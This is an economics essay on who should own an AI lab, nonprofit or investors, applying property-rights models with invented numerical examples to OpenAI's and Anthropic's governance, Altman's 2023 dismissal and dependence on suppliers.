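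In an AI lab, speed takes the place of cost-cutting. A lab that shortens its tests earns revenue sooner, and people outside it bear much of the extra risk. Suppose the nonprofit stands in for the government and counts all of that risk, while the investors and managers who run the lab care only about money. Each unit of speed earns them 4 and does some damage, and each unit of safety improvement is worth 4 to the nonprofit. As before, spending k² adds 2k units, and half of what the managers contribute would stay if they left. These numbers are invented, and the totals below are calculated from them using the 1997 model's rules.

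| Damage from each unit of speed | Total net gain if the investors own | Total net gain if the nonprofit owns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | −12 | 7 |

Investor control is better until the damage reaches about 2.5, or roughly 60% of what speed earns. Part of its advantage comes from safety work. Investors in control spend 4 on safety improvements, compared with 1 under nonprofit control, because they can charge the nonprofit for them. If the nonprofit had no money, it couldn't buy these improvements, and the investors would have no reason to make them.

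The last row lies outside the original model because Hart and colleagues assume that the damage never exceeds the saving. They acknowledge that it could, and this is the most important case for AI, since a few weeks' lead over a competitor might be worth far less than the harm from an accident it causes. In that case, the nonprofit would refuse to approve the extra speed that investors would choose.

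Besley and Ghatak observe that the trade-off is milder if the contractor cares about quality. Suppose each unit of speed does damage of 3 and the investors count 1 of it as their own loss. Their pursuit of speed then causes a net loss of 3 instead of 8. Investors with some concern for the mission are therefore safer owners than purely commercial ones, although they would still hurry too much.

### What rules and customers can enforce

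If contracts could prevent the damage, ownership would matter less. Prison contracts can be very detailed. Hart and colleagues describe an American accreditation scheme with 463 standards, which specify, for example, the number of meals and the hours of staff training. But many only require a prison to have a written policy and don't specify its content. A contract could similarly require an AI lab to test every model for dangerous abilities without ensuring that its staff search thoroughly.

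The evidence from prisons is suggestive but limited. In Tennessee, a state review found that one private and two public prisons were all of high quality, but over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor saved money by hiring former warehouse guards, which the contract allowed. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The contractor had also broken the contract's rules on training, and the government had done little about it.

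Customers can discipline a private owner if they can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues think this works better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. AI companies have some commercial reason to invest in safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer system. Competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. But this protects outsiders only to the extent that harm to them also costs a customer money.

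### The right to stop

Hart and colleagues' clearest cases for public ownership are police forces and armies. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him immediately. If a private company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait until the company clearly broke its contract, which might be too late. Similarly, a nonprofit that owns an AI lab can halt a training run because the early results look worrying, whereas a nonprofit with only a contract would have to show that the lab had broken it.

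An extreme version of the running example shows what this right is worth. Suppose each unit harms outsiders by 8 and the nonprofit now counts that harm, so its value for a unit falls from 5 to −3. The investor still values a unit at 1. If the nonprofit owns the project, it will shelve whatever the investor builds, so the investor builds nothing and nobody loses.

If the investor owns the project, it can threaten to go ahead with the release. The nonprofit would pay up to 3 per unit to stop it, and the investor would accept anything above 1, so they settle on 2. The investor therefore has a reason to spend 4 developing 4 units it never intends to release, because it can then collect 8 for shelving them. A nonprofit that couldn't pay couldn't stop the release. This example goes beyond Besley and Ghatak's model, which assumes that both valuations are positive.

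An investor who expects the nonprofit to use its right to stop the project will contribute less. With the original valuations, the investor's reward under nonprofit control is 2 if the project is certain to go ahead. The reward falls to about 1.3 if there is a one in three chance that the nonprofit will halt the project, and to 1 if the chance is one in two, which is no better than the investor would have as owner. A nonprofit worried about speed may welcome some of this reduction in effort, but it can't choose which work the investor cuts, and the investor may cut back on safety engineering as readily as on capability work.

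Stopping one lab also doesn't directly restrain the others. In Gan's main scenario, if one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three observed the same limit. No such limit exists, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict the pace of development.

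Rivals might respond more strongly to a lab whose restraint they could see and believe. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that, when the risk is high enough, each prefer to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see what the other does, one can stop, expecting the other to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to caution can make competitors slow down. A nonprofit with secure control could make such a commitment more believable, because it would gain less from breaking it than ordinary shareholders would. Rivals would still need a way to check that the lab was keeping its commitment, but AI companies often keep their most capable models private, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out.

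## When investors or staff are indispensable

In the running example, a nonprofit that owns the lab can carry on without its investor, keeping all of its own work and half of the investor's. But a lab whose cloud supplier switched off the machines might not be able to run its models, and a lab whose researchers all resigned would struggle to build new ones. Halonen-Akatwijuka extended the Besley-Ghatak model to cases like these and found that the best owner of a public good is not always the party that cares most about it.

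### Who can do without whom

If the partners split up, it matters how much of a party's work stays when that party leaves (the spillover) and whether the work is still useful when the other party leaves. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's examples, most of a plan that the partners have written down stays, while charismatic leadership leaves with the leader. A party is indispensable if its partner's work is no longer useful without it. This may be because of the party's skills or because it has no competitors, like a government that is the only buyer of prison places.

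Besley and Ghatak's Assumption 1 is that a party's work survives a split better under its own ownership. In effect, this requires both parties to be fairly easy to replace. Suppose a nonprofit's researchers write training software that only a supplier's engineers can keep running. If the nonprofit owns the lab and the engineers leave, the software is useless. If the supplier owns the lab and the researchers leave, the engineers may still get half the value out of the software. The researchers' work then survives a split better under the supplier's ownership, which violates Assumption 1.

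Halonen-Akatwijuka assumes only that a breakdown never makes a contribution more valuable. For a nonprofit that cares more than its investor, each party then invests until these conditions hold:

- Nonprofit: ½(θN + θI) × bN + ½(θN − θI) × BN = 1
- Investor: ½(θN + θI) × bI − ½(θN − θI) × BI = 1

Here bN is the amount of the public good that the nonprofit's last dollar adds if the parties stay together, and BN is the amount it adds if they split up. bI and BI are the same amounts for the investor's last dollar. The first term gives each party half of the joint value of its work. The second term is the effect on its bargaining position, which is positive for the nonprofit and negative for the investor because the nonprofit cares more about whatever survives a split.

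With the running example's valuations of 5 and 1, the nonprofit's marginal reward is 3 + 2s and the investor's is 3 − 2s, where s is the share of that party's own contribution that would still be useful after a split. Ownership affects the rewards only through s:

| Who owns the project | s if the other party is replaceable | s if the other party is indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| The party that did the work | 1 | 0 |
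| The other party | ½ | ½ |
| Both jointly | 0 | 0 |

A good arrangement makes s high for the nonprofit and low for the investor. In the Besley-Ghatak case, each party's work survives a split better when that party owns the project, and under Proposition 1 both invest more if the nonprofit is the owner. If each party's work survives better when the other owns the project, both invest more under investor ownership. If one party's work survives better under its own ownership and the other's does not, each ownership structure encourages one party to invest and discourages the other, so ownership should be chosen to encourage the more important investment.

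### Four cases

The figures below show the joint surplus in the running example, with the nonprofit's and the investor's marginal rewards in brackets. They come from applying Halonen-Akatwijuka's conditions to the example's invented numbers.

| Who is indispensable | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 (5, 2) | 54 (3, 3) | 43 (4, 1) |
| Investor | 47 (3, 2) | 54 (3, 3) | 43 (4, 1) |
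| Nonprofit | 55 (5, 2) | 54 (3, 3) | 59 (4, 3) |
| Both | 47 (3, 2) | 54 (3, 3) | 59 (4, 3) |

An AI lab that depends on a commercial partner is closest to the case in which only the investor is indispensable. Joint surplus under nonprofit ownership then falls from 55 to 47, entirely because the nonprofit does less. Everything it builds would be useless if the investor left, so for each unit it adds, it must pay the investor 2 more to stay. This lowers the nonprofit's reward from 5 to 3, while the investor's stays at 2. Joint ownership, which gives each side a veto, would raise the investor's reward to 3 and leave the nonprofit's at 3.

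Halonen-Akatwijuka proves this in general in Proposition 5. When the party that cares less is indispensable, sole ownership by the party that cares more is never better than joint ownership. It is worse whenever part of the investor's work would remain useful after the investor left.

The nonprofit itself would prefer to share control here. As sole owner, it would pay the investor 16 and end up with a gain of 25, while the investor would gain 22. Under joint ownership, each would gain 27. When the investor was replaceable, the nonprofit had to offer at least 13 to get the investor to give up a veto. Now the nonprofit should be willing to give the investor a veto without asking for anything in return.

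It would also keep its power to stop the project. It would lose only the right to continue without the investor, which would be of little use to it.

Investor ownership can be even better if the nonprofit's investment matters more, although this seems backwards. The nonprofit's work is useless without the investor, but half of it would survive under the investor if the nonprofit left. Giving the investor sole ownership therefore strengthens the nonprofit's bargaining position and raises its reward from 3 to 4. With these numbers, the investor should be sole owner if a dollar from the nonprofit achieves more than 3.2 times as much as a dollar from the investor. If none of the nonprofit's work would survive its departure, this advantage disappears and joint ownership is best.

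When only the nonprofit is indispensable, joint surplus under investor ownership rises from 43 to 59. The investor's work would now be lost if the nonprofit left, and that loss would hurt the nonprofit far more than the investor. The nonprofit therefore pays the investor 2 for each unit the investor adds, which raises the investor's reward per unit from 1 to 3. For private goods, Hart and Moore found that an indispensable party should own the asset. Here the investor is the better owner even though the nonprofit is indispensable, because a party that cares a lot about the result can't gain much by threatening to destroy it.

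The investor isn't always the best owner in such cases. Under Proposition 4, joint ownership is never best when the keener party is indispensable, and sole ownership should go to whichever party has the key investment. This assumes that the investor is replaceable and that some, but not all, of each party's work would stay behind. In the example, the nonprofit should own the project if a dollar from the nonprofit achieves more than about 2.3 times as much as a dollar from the investor.

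When both are indispensable, these effects combine. As owners, the nonprofit does less and the investor does more, and investor ownership is the best of the three, at 59. Proposition 2 covers all these cases. If one party is indispensable, the other invests at least as much when the party that cares less owns the lab.

OpenAI's nonprofit probably came closest to being indispensable in its first years, when it employed the researchers. If a lab's nonprofit now mainly provides oversight, the investor could run the lab without it, though perhaps less safely.

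Few investors are completely indispensable, so whether a nonprofit should share control depends on how much of its own work would become useless if the investor left. Sole nonprofit ownership still beats joint ownership if at least about 79% of that work would remain useful. Assumption 1 holds if more than half would. Joint ownership, with its shared veto, can therefore be better even when the nonprofit's dependence is within the range that Besley and Ghatak's model allows.

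Extreme dependence has milder consequences than the table suggests. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's model, the nonprofit's work becomes useless if the indispensable investor leaves, but half of the investor's own contribution still produces something. If a lab can't run anything without its supplier's machines, that half is useless too. Nonprofit ownership and joint ownership then give the same incentives and the same joint surplus of 54, because either party can stop the project.

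### Machines and other things that stay

Halonen-Akatwijuka's remaining result, Proposition 3, covers contributions that stay entirely in the project, with physical capital as the main example. A party making such a contribution invests at least as much when the party that cares less is the owner.

Suppose an investor in the running example builds a data centre on the lab's own land and neither party is indispensable. If the nonprofit owns the project, the investor can't take the building away, so it has nothing to bargain with and its reward falls from 2 to 1, the same as it would get as owner. Joint surplus is 46 under nonprofit ownership and 43 under investor ownership, but 54 under joint ownership, where the investor could stop the nonprofit from using the building.

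This matters less for AI labs than it first appears, because the parties can usually write a contract for a building. Most labs also rent their computing power, so the supplier keeps the machines if the parties fall out. What the lab has already made with those machines stays, above all its trained models.

### Who is indispensable in an AI lab

An investor's power over a lab depends on what the investor has yet to provide. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft could not take back money that OpenAI had already spent, however important that money had been.

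| What the lab needs | If one provider withdraws | If all such providers withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid | No effect | No effect |
| The next funding round | Other investors may replace it | The lab must live on its revenue and savings |
| Computing power | Depends on whether others have spare capacity | The lab's models stop running |
| Key staff | The lab usually continues | The lab keeps its models but can't develop them |

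A lab can do without any single investor more easily than it can do without investors altogether. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in May 2026 that without funding "there is no big computer". He likened the gap between what a lab could build with and without large sums to the difference between a cat and an ant, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But investors don't negotiate as one party, so two dozen of them can't easily threaten to withdraw together, although each may decline to invest in a lab that looks unprofitable. Their influence comes from the terms on which the lab can raise money, and a nonprofit can't bargain that influence away with a single payment.

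A rich lab depends less on investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Anthropic could therefore go for some time without another funding round, provided its revenue holds up.

Microsoft had a much stronger hold on OpenAI because it supplied computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes this remark and adds that much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of credits for its cloud service. OpenAI at that time looked very much like a nonprofit-owned project with an indispensable investor.

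Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. Nadella called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports. But Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's technology, so it would have kept access to part of OpenAI's work after a split.

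OpenAI has since found other suppliers. It still promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services when it reorganised in October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. When Amazon agreed to invest in February 2026, OpenAI enlarged an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. OpenAI also had a deal with Google's cloud business (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

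In April 2026 Microsoft gave up most of its remaining exclusive rights. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, OpenAI can serve customers through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear on its service first, but it could no longer paralyse OpenAI as easily as in 2023.

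Anthropic has relied on a wider range of suppliers from the start of its latest expansion. It has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for at least $389.9 billion of this, and the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda also supply it. Chip leases could bring the total commitment to $750 billion.

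Having several suppliers helps only if they can stand in for one another. Suppose five suppliers each run a fifth of a nonprofit's work and none has spare capacity. If the nonprofit bargained with each separately, it would pay each a fifth of what a single indispensable supplier could demand. The total payment would be the same, and the nonprofit's reward would still be 3. If the other four could take over half of a departing supplier's work, the payments would halve and the reward would rise to 4. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has already ordered, so its suppliers may have little room to replace one another at short notice.

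Anthropic has nevertheless kept formal control from its suppliers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among them. Halonen-Akatwijuka's result would support giving a veto to a single supplier that Anthropic couldn't replace, but the case for a veto is much weaker with several suppliers that can partly replace one another.

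### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, formal control gave OpenAI's board little power against its staff and its main supplier together. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, and they dismissed Altman on 17 November. One director later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

Nadella testified that Microsoft had no warning and could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. Greg Brockman decided to leave with Altman, and employees threatened to resign in large numbers. Microsoft promised them all jobs. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

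The staff also had money at stake. Outside investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value OpenAI at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. A sale that went through in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had approved the dismissal resigned. The board had used its right to exclude somebody from the company, as the theory says an owner can. But if everyone else had left with Altman, the nonprofit would have kept the code and the models with hardly anyone to develop them. Microsoft would have had the machines, a licence to the technology and most of the people. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's terms, Microsoft and the staff were together indispensable to the nonprofit, but they could probably have managed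 without it.

Neither Microsoft nor the staff could have applied the same pressure alone. OpenAI has survived the departure of many important people, including Anthropic's founders and later Sutskever. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps some shares, and the lab finds a replacement. Microsoft's offer made it safe for hundreds of people to leave at once, which made their threat to leave believable.

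In the model, a nonprofit with an indispensable partner pays that partner to stay. OpenAI's nonprofit had very little cash, so its directors instead gave way on who would run the company and who would sit on the board. The model doesn't include concessions of this kind, because its owner always remains the owner.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former Gates Foundation head, whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella said people at OpenAI had asked for Microsoft's opinions and the board was free to ignore them. The board did have that formal right, but directors who had just seen Microsoft offer to hire their entire staff might have hesitated to use it.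 Because the objections were commercial, they don't show that Microsoft wanted a board less concerned with safety.

Most employees' motives are also unclear. They may have feared for their shares, trusted Altman with the mission more than they trusted the directors, or objected to a decision that nobody had explained. Any of these motives would have led to the same threat to resign, but only the first fits the idea that staff who owned shares forced a public-spirited board to put profit first.

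### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* centres on that idea. Oliver Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon their social aims. In their account, a bidder offers to buy the company, planning to make it more profitable by, for instance, polluting more. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, since one person's shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this and choose the dirtier strategy themselves. Even without a bidder, many directors believe the law requires them to maximise share value.

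OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders of this kind. The Harvard article argues that the main danger comes instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. A lab's researchers and cloud provider can stop its work, while an ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the lab can only sell or complain.

Shares also give employees and suppliers a reason to favour faster and riskier development, because they gain more if it succeeds. An employee on a fixed salary or a supplier waiting for payment gains little from a successful risk and loses a good deal from a failed one, so both have good reason to prefer a stable company. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash, so the labs that most need scarce talent and computing power turn their own staff and suppliers into the most powerful opponents of their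 missions.

The article considers several remedies:

- A lab could give its staff more shares if it met safety targets over, say, three years. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear only long after the shares have been paid out. The article suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust should judge the results, since a board that had drifted could not be relied on to do it.
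- A lab could issue bonds that it needn't repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap loans that turn into shares if its founders abandon them. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash. Few investors are likely to want such bonds.

Lack of cash is now a weaker explanation for paying employees in shares. A company with $131 billion in hand could offer very high salaries instead, although this would not affect the shares its employees already own.

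The best reply to the article is that OpenAI's crisis depended on unusual circumstances. Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and was ready to employ its staff within days. The directors had given those staff no convincing reason to stay. Even so, Nadella said a mass departure would have been bad for Microsoft as well as for OpenAI, according to The American Bazaar, and he helped Altman return instead. A board that explained itself and had several suppliers might well have prevailed. The article describes its account of what happened as speculative, and one episode can't establish that drift is inevitable.

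This reply is more convincing about suppliers than about staff. OpenAI and Anthropic can now turn to other cloud providers, but no contract with Amazon or Google would replace a research team that left together. Having more suppliers also doesn't remove the pressure to earn money. Anthropic owes much of its $475 billion in commitments even if customers barely use its models, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn quotes its warning to investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. A board in that position may favour speed even if no one threatens it.

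Anthropic has given its staff a limited formal say. Employees other than the founders will receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the trust chooses four directors, and its decisions about only one of those seats can go to an employee vote. If the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to the employees. The staff can't start such a vote themselves, but it would let the trustees learn of the employees' opposition before anyone threatened to resign.

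## Bargaining power and bargaining that can fail

The examples so far assume that the nonprofit and the investor always reach a deal and split the extra gain from it equally. But the main obstacle to OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation was the company's talks with Microsoft, which took nearly a year, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). Patrick Schmitz has spent more than a decade relaxing both assumptions. His work shows that unequal bargaining power threatens the rule that the party that cares more about the project should own it, while friction in the talks threatens Besley and Ghatak's other claim, that ownership shouldn't depend on which party is better at the work.

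### When one side bargains better

Let π be the nonprofit's share of the extra gain from agreement, which has been one half until now. In his 2012 paper, Schmitz allows it to take any value from 0 to 1. The nonprofit's payment to the investor, worked out in the same way as for an equal split, is then:

payment = [(1 − π)θN − πθI] × (b − B)

Call the part in square brackets t. It is what the nonprofit pays for each unit that a breakdown would destroy. With an equal split, t is 2 in the running example, as before. The parties' marginal rewards are then:

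| | Nonprofit owns | Investor owns |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's marginal reward | θN | θN − (1 − λ)t |
| Investor's marginal reward | θI + (1 − λ)t | θI |

If t is positive, both parties invest more when the nonprofit is the owner. If t is negative, both invest more when the investor is. The nonprofit should therefore own the project when

πθI < (1 − π)θN

With valuations of 5 and 1, this holds unless π exceeds 5/6. The figures below come from applying Schmitz's formulas to the running example, where both parties can invest and half of a departing party's work stays behind.

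| Nonprofit's share of the extra gain (π) | Payment per unit at risk (t) | Joint surplus if the nonprofit owns | Joint surplus if the investor owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 64.75 | 34.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 55 | 43 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 1 | −1 | 40.75 | 46.75 |

The weaker bargainer has the stronger claim to ownership. An owner keeps its own work if the talks fail, so it never has to bargain over that work, and its incentive to invest doesn't depend on π. The parties bargain only over what the non-owner has contributed. Bargaining power therefore encourages investment only when the non-owner has it, and giving the owner more of it only weakens its partner's incentive to invest.

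The nonprofit can be better off with less bargaining power. As owner in the running example, it gains 41 if the extra gain is split equally but only 30.5 if it takes all of it, because the investor then does very little. It gains the most, 43, when it takes one sixth.

The nonprofit is safe from this reversal only if it values the good much more than the investor does. If it values the good at 1.2 and the investor at 1, the investor should own the project once the nonprofit's share passes about 55%. If they value the good equally, the weaker bargainer should always own the project. Schmitz concludes that Besley and Ghatak misidentified what is special about public goods. Their rule that the party who values the good more should own the project depends on an equal split, but which party has the better technology doesn't affect who should own it under any split.

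Being able to wait can give a party bargaining power, because it can turn down a poor offer and make a counteroffer. OpenAI could not easily wait in 2025. SoftBank, the investment firm Thrive and others had made part of their funding conditional on the reorganisation, Nolan reports, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to go ahead. Microsoft threatened to stall, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Stalling would have blocked OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, while Microsoft kept its existing rights to revenue and profits.

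Those existing rights were part of Microsoft's default payoff, so they strengthened its bargaining position. OpenAI's hurry reduced its own bargaining power, which strengthens the case for nonprofit ownership under Schmitz's formula. But a weak bargainer also pays more. In the running example, the nonprofit pays the investor 4 with an equal split but 17.5 if π is 0, and a nonprofit without money can't pay that.

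Economists also disagree about whether default payoffs should count in this way. Under the "deal-me-out" rule, the parties split the project's whole value equally unless one of them would do better without a deal. That party then gets only its default payoff. For private goods, choosing this rule over the usual one can change who should own the asset. Schmitz (2014), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered*, finds that for public goods, the party that values the good more should be the owner under either rule.

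The running example gives the same answer if only the investor can invest. When the nonprofit owns the project, neither side's default payoff reaches half the total of 6 per unit, so the investor gets 3 for each unit it adds. When the investor owns it, the nonprofit would get 5 per unit without a deal, which leaves the investor with 1.

### Talks that break down by chance

Economists such as Bengt Holmström, John Roberts and Oliver Williamson have long criticised the property rights theory for assuming that talks always end in an efficient agreement. Schmitz (2015), in *Government versus private ownership of public goods: The role of bargaining frictions*, instead assumes that talks may break down for reasons unrelated to the project. He finds that the best owner then depends on technology as well as valuations, much as it does for private goods.

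Suppose only the investor can invest in the running example, and the talks fail with probability p. If the nonprofit owns the project, the investor gets 2 for each unit when the talks succeed and 0.5 when they fail, because half of its work is lost and it values the rest at 1. Its marginal reward is therefore 2 − 1.5p. On average, each unit is worth 6 − 3p to the two parties together. Joint surplus is 20 − 24p + 6.75p².

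If the investor owns the project, joint surplus is 11 whether or not bargaining breaks down, because the investor can finish the project without the nonprofit. Nonprofit ownership gives a higher expected joint surplus until the chance of a breakdown reaches about 43%.

Joint ownership, which gives each party a veto, is more vulnerable to failed talks. It gave the highest joint surplus in this case when talks always succeeded, but if they break down, the whole surplus is lost.

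| Chance of breakdown | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 27 | 11 |
| 10% | 17.7 | 21.9 | 11 |
| 35% | 12.4 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 6.8 | 11 |

Joint ownership is best when the chance that bargaining fails is below about 29%, nonprofit ownership is best between 29% and 43%, and investor ownership is best above that. The investor would still work harder under nonprofit ownership than as owner until the chance of failure reaches two in three. Investor ownership becomes better at 43% because failed bargaining under nonprofit ownership wastes so much of the work.

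If both parties can invest equally well, the risk of breakdown strengthens the case for nonprofit ownership. Its lead over investor ownership grows from 12 to 15 as the chance of breakdown rises from zero to one half, because the nonprofit makes the larger contribution and can't lose it as owner. Nonprofit ownership nearly ties with joint ownership, in which the parties share a veto, when talks always succeed (55 to 54), but leads by 52.7 to 43.7 when the chance of breakdown is 10%.

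In this version, technology affects who should own the project only once the chance of breakdown passes 43%. At 50%, the investor should own it if a dollar from the investor achieves more than about 12 times as much as a dollar from the nonprofit. This threshold is high because the example assumes a large gap in valuations.

It is hard to say how often such talks fail, because companies rarely announce the deals they didn't make. In one case that became public, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to test each other's models but dropped the plan after it had reached the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Those two are competitors, so a partner that holds a quarter of the shares would presumably have tried harder to reach a deal. Microsoft and OpenAI have reached an agreement each time so far, though slowly.

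### A cost of reaching the table

Talks can also fail to start. In Müller and Schmitz's model, the party that invests must incur a fixed cost before it can negotiate. The cost might be the time needed to prepare, study the law, or describe the situations the agreement should cover.

Suppose again that the nonprofit owns the project and only the investor can invest. An investor who plans to negotiate spends 4, adds 4 units and receives 8, so it gains 4 minus the cost of the talks. An investor who plans to leave without negotiating spends 0.25 and gains 0.25. The investor therefore negotiates only if the talks cost less than 3.75.

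This is a separate hold-up problem. Once the investor had done the work, it would pay up to 6 to negotiate, because its half of the extra gain is 6. If the talks cost 5, it would therefore enter them, but it would receive only 8 after spending 9 in total on the work and the talks. Because it foresees this loss, it does hardly any work.

| Cost of talks to the investor | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns |
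|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 27 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 24 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 0 | 11 |

When the cost of opening talks reaches 3.75, joint surplus under nonprofit ownership drops from 16.25 to 2.75, and the investor should be the owner if the choice is between the two of them. Under a shared veto, the parties still open talks until the cost reaches 9, because the investor would get nothing without a deal and is therefore willing to bear a higher cost to reach one. A cost of opening talks can therefore count in favour of shared control, even though the risk of a breakdown counts against it.

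By the same logic, Müller and Schmitz find that it can be better to give ownership to the party that does none of the work and cares less about the project. Suppose the party doing all the work values the project at 1 and the other values it at 0.8. Besley and Ghatak's rule and the older rule for private goods would both make the working party the owner. But as owner, it may not bother to negotiate, because 80% of its work is still useful without a deal. If the other party owns the project, only 40% is useful without a deal, so the working party has a strong reason to negotiate.

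Müller and Schmitz illustrate this with an investment of x that produces √x units. With those numbers, the less keen party should own the project, although it contributes nothing, when talks cost between about 0.08 and 0.18:

| Cost of talks | Joint surplus if the keener party, which does the work, owns | Joint surplus if the other party owns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
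| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The result holds only in a narrow range and needs two parties who care roughly equally about the project. Müller and Schmitz note that it could never occur in the version where talks break down by chance, because there a poor default does not make agreement more likely. For an AI lab, the result would describe a nonprofit whose own researchers do the work and manage so well alone that they never negotiate with a partner who could make the work more useful.

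The cost of negotiating probably has little effect on a lab's largest deals. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when the reorganisation ended, and a year of lawyers' and executives' time costs little by comparison. The cost matters more for the hundreds of minor questions that a partnership raises and nobody formally negotiates, such as whose engineers should rewrite a piece of networking code. Müller and Schmitz find that when negotiating costs are prohibitive, the party doing the work should be in charge. This suggests leaving a cloud supplier in charge of everyday engineering even where a nonprofit controls the lab.

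### What each side keeps to itself

So far each party has known exactly how much the other values the project. An investor that knows the nonprofit values a unit at 5 can ask for a price the nonprofit will accept. An investor that has to guess may ask for too much.

In Schmitz's 2021 model, both parties invest before either learns what the good is worth to it. Each then learns privately whether its valuation is 1 or 0. The expected valuations, written θ as before, lie between one half and 1. One party, chosen at random, makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, the non-owner's work is lost.

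An investor who values the good highly and gets to make the offer to a nonprofit owner can stay in the project for free and gain 1 for each unit it has added, or demand a payment of 1 per unit and gain 2 per unit if the nonprofit agrees. Demanding payment has the higher expected gain because the nonprofit is more likely than not to value the good highly. But sometimes the nonprofit places no value on the good and refuses to pay, so the investor's work is wasted even though the investor wanted it used. If both expected valuations are 0.75, valuable work is lost in this way about 19% of the time.

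The owner's work never goes to waste, so giving ownership to the party with the lower costs now matters more. If the two parties have the same expected valuation, the one with the lower costs should be the owner. If they have the same costs, it should still be the one with the higher expected valuation. When the two considerations conflict, either party may be the better owner. The next table applies Schmitz's formulas to an investor with an expected valuation of 0.7.

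| Nonprofit's expected valuation | The investor should own if its costs are below this share of the nonprofit's |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 0.99 | Never |

Technology therefore matters from the start when the two parties care roughly equally, and stops mattering only when the nonprofit is almost certain to value the result. Schmitz's assumptions keep the parties' expected valuations within a factor of two of each other, which excludes a nonprofit that cares five times as much as its investor. The model fits best where the investor shares the mission and has much better engineers. In that situation, the argument for nonprofit control already looked weak when the two sides disagreed about design.

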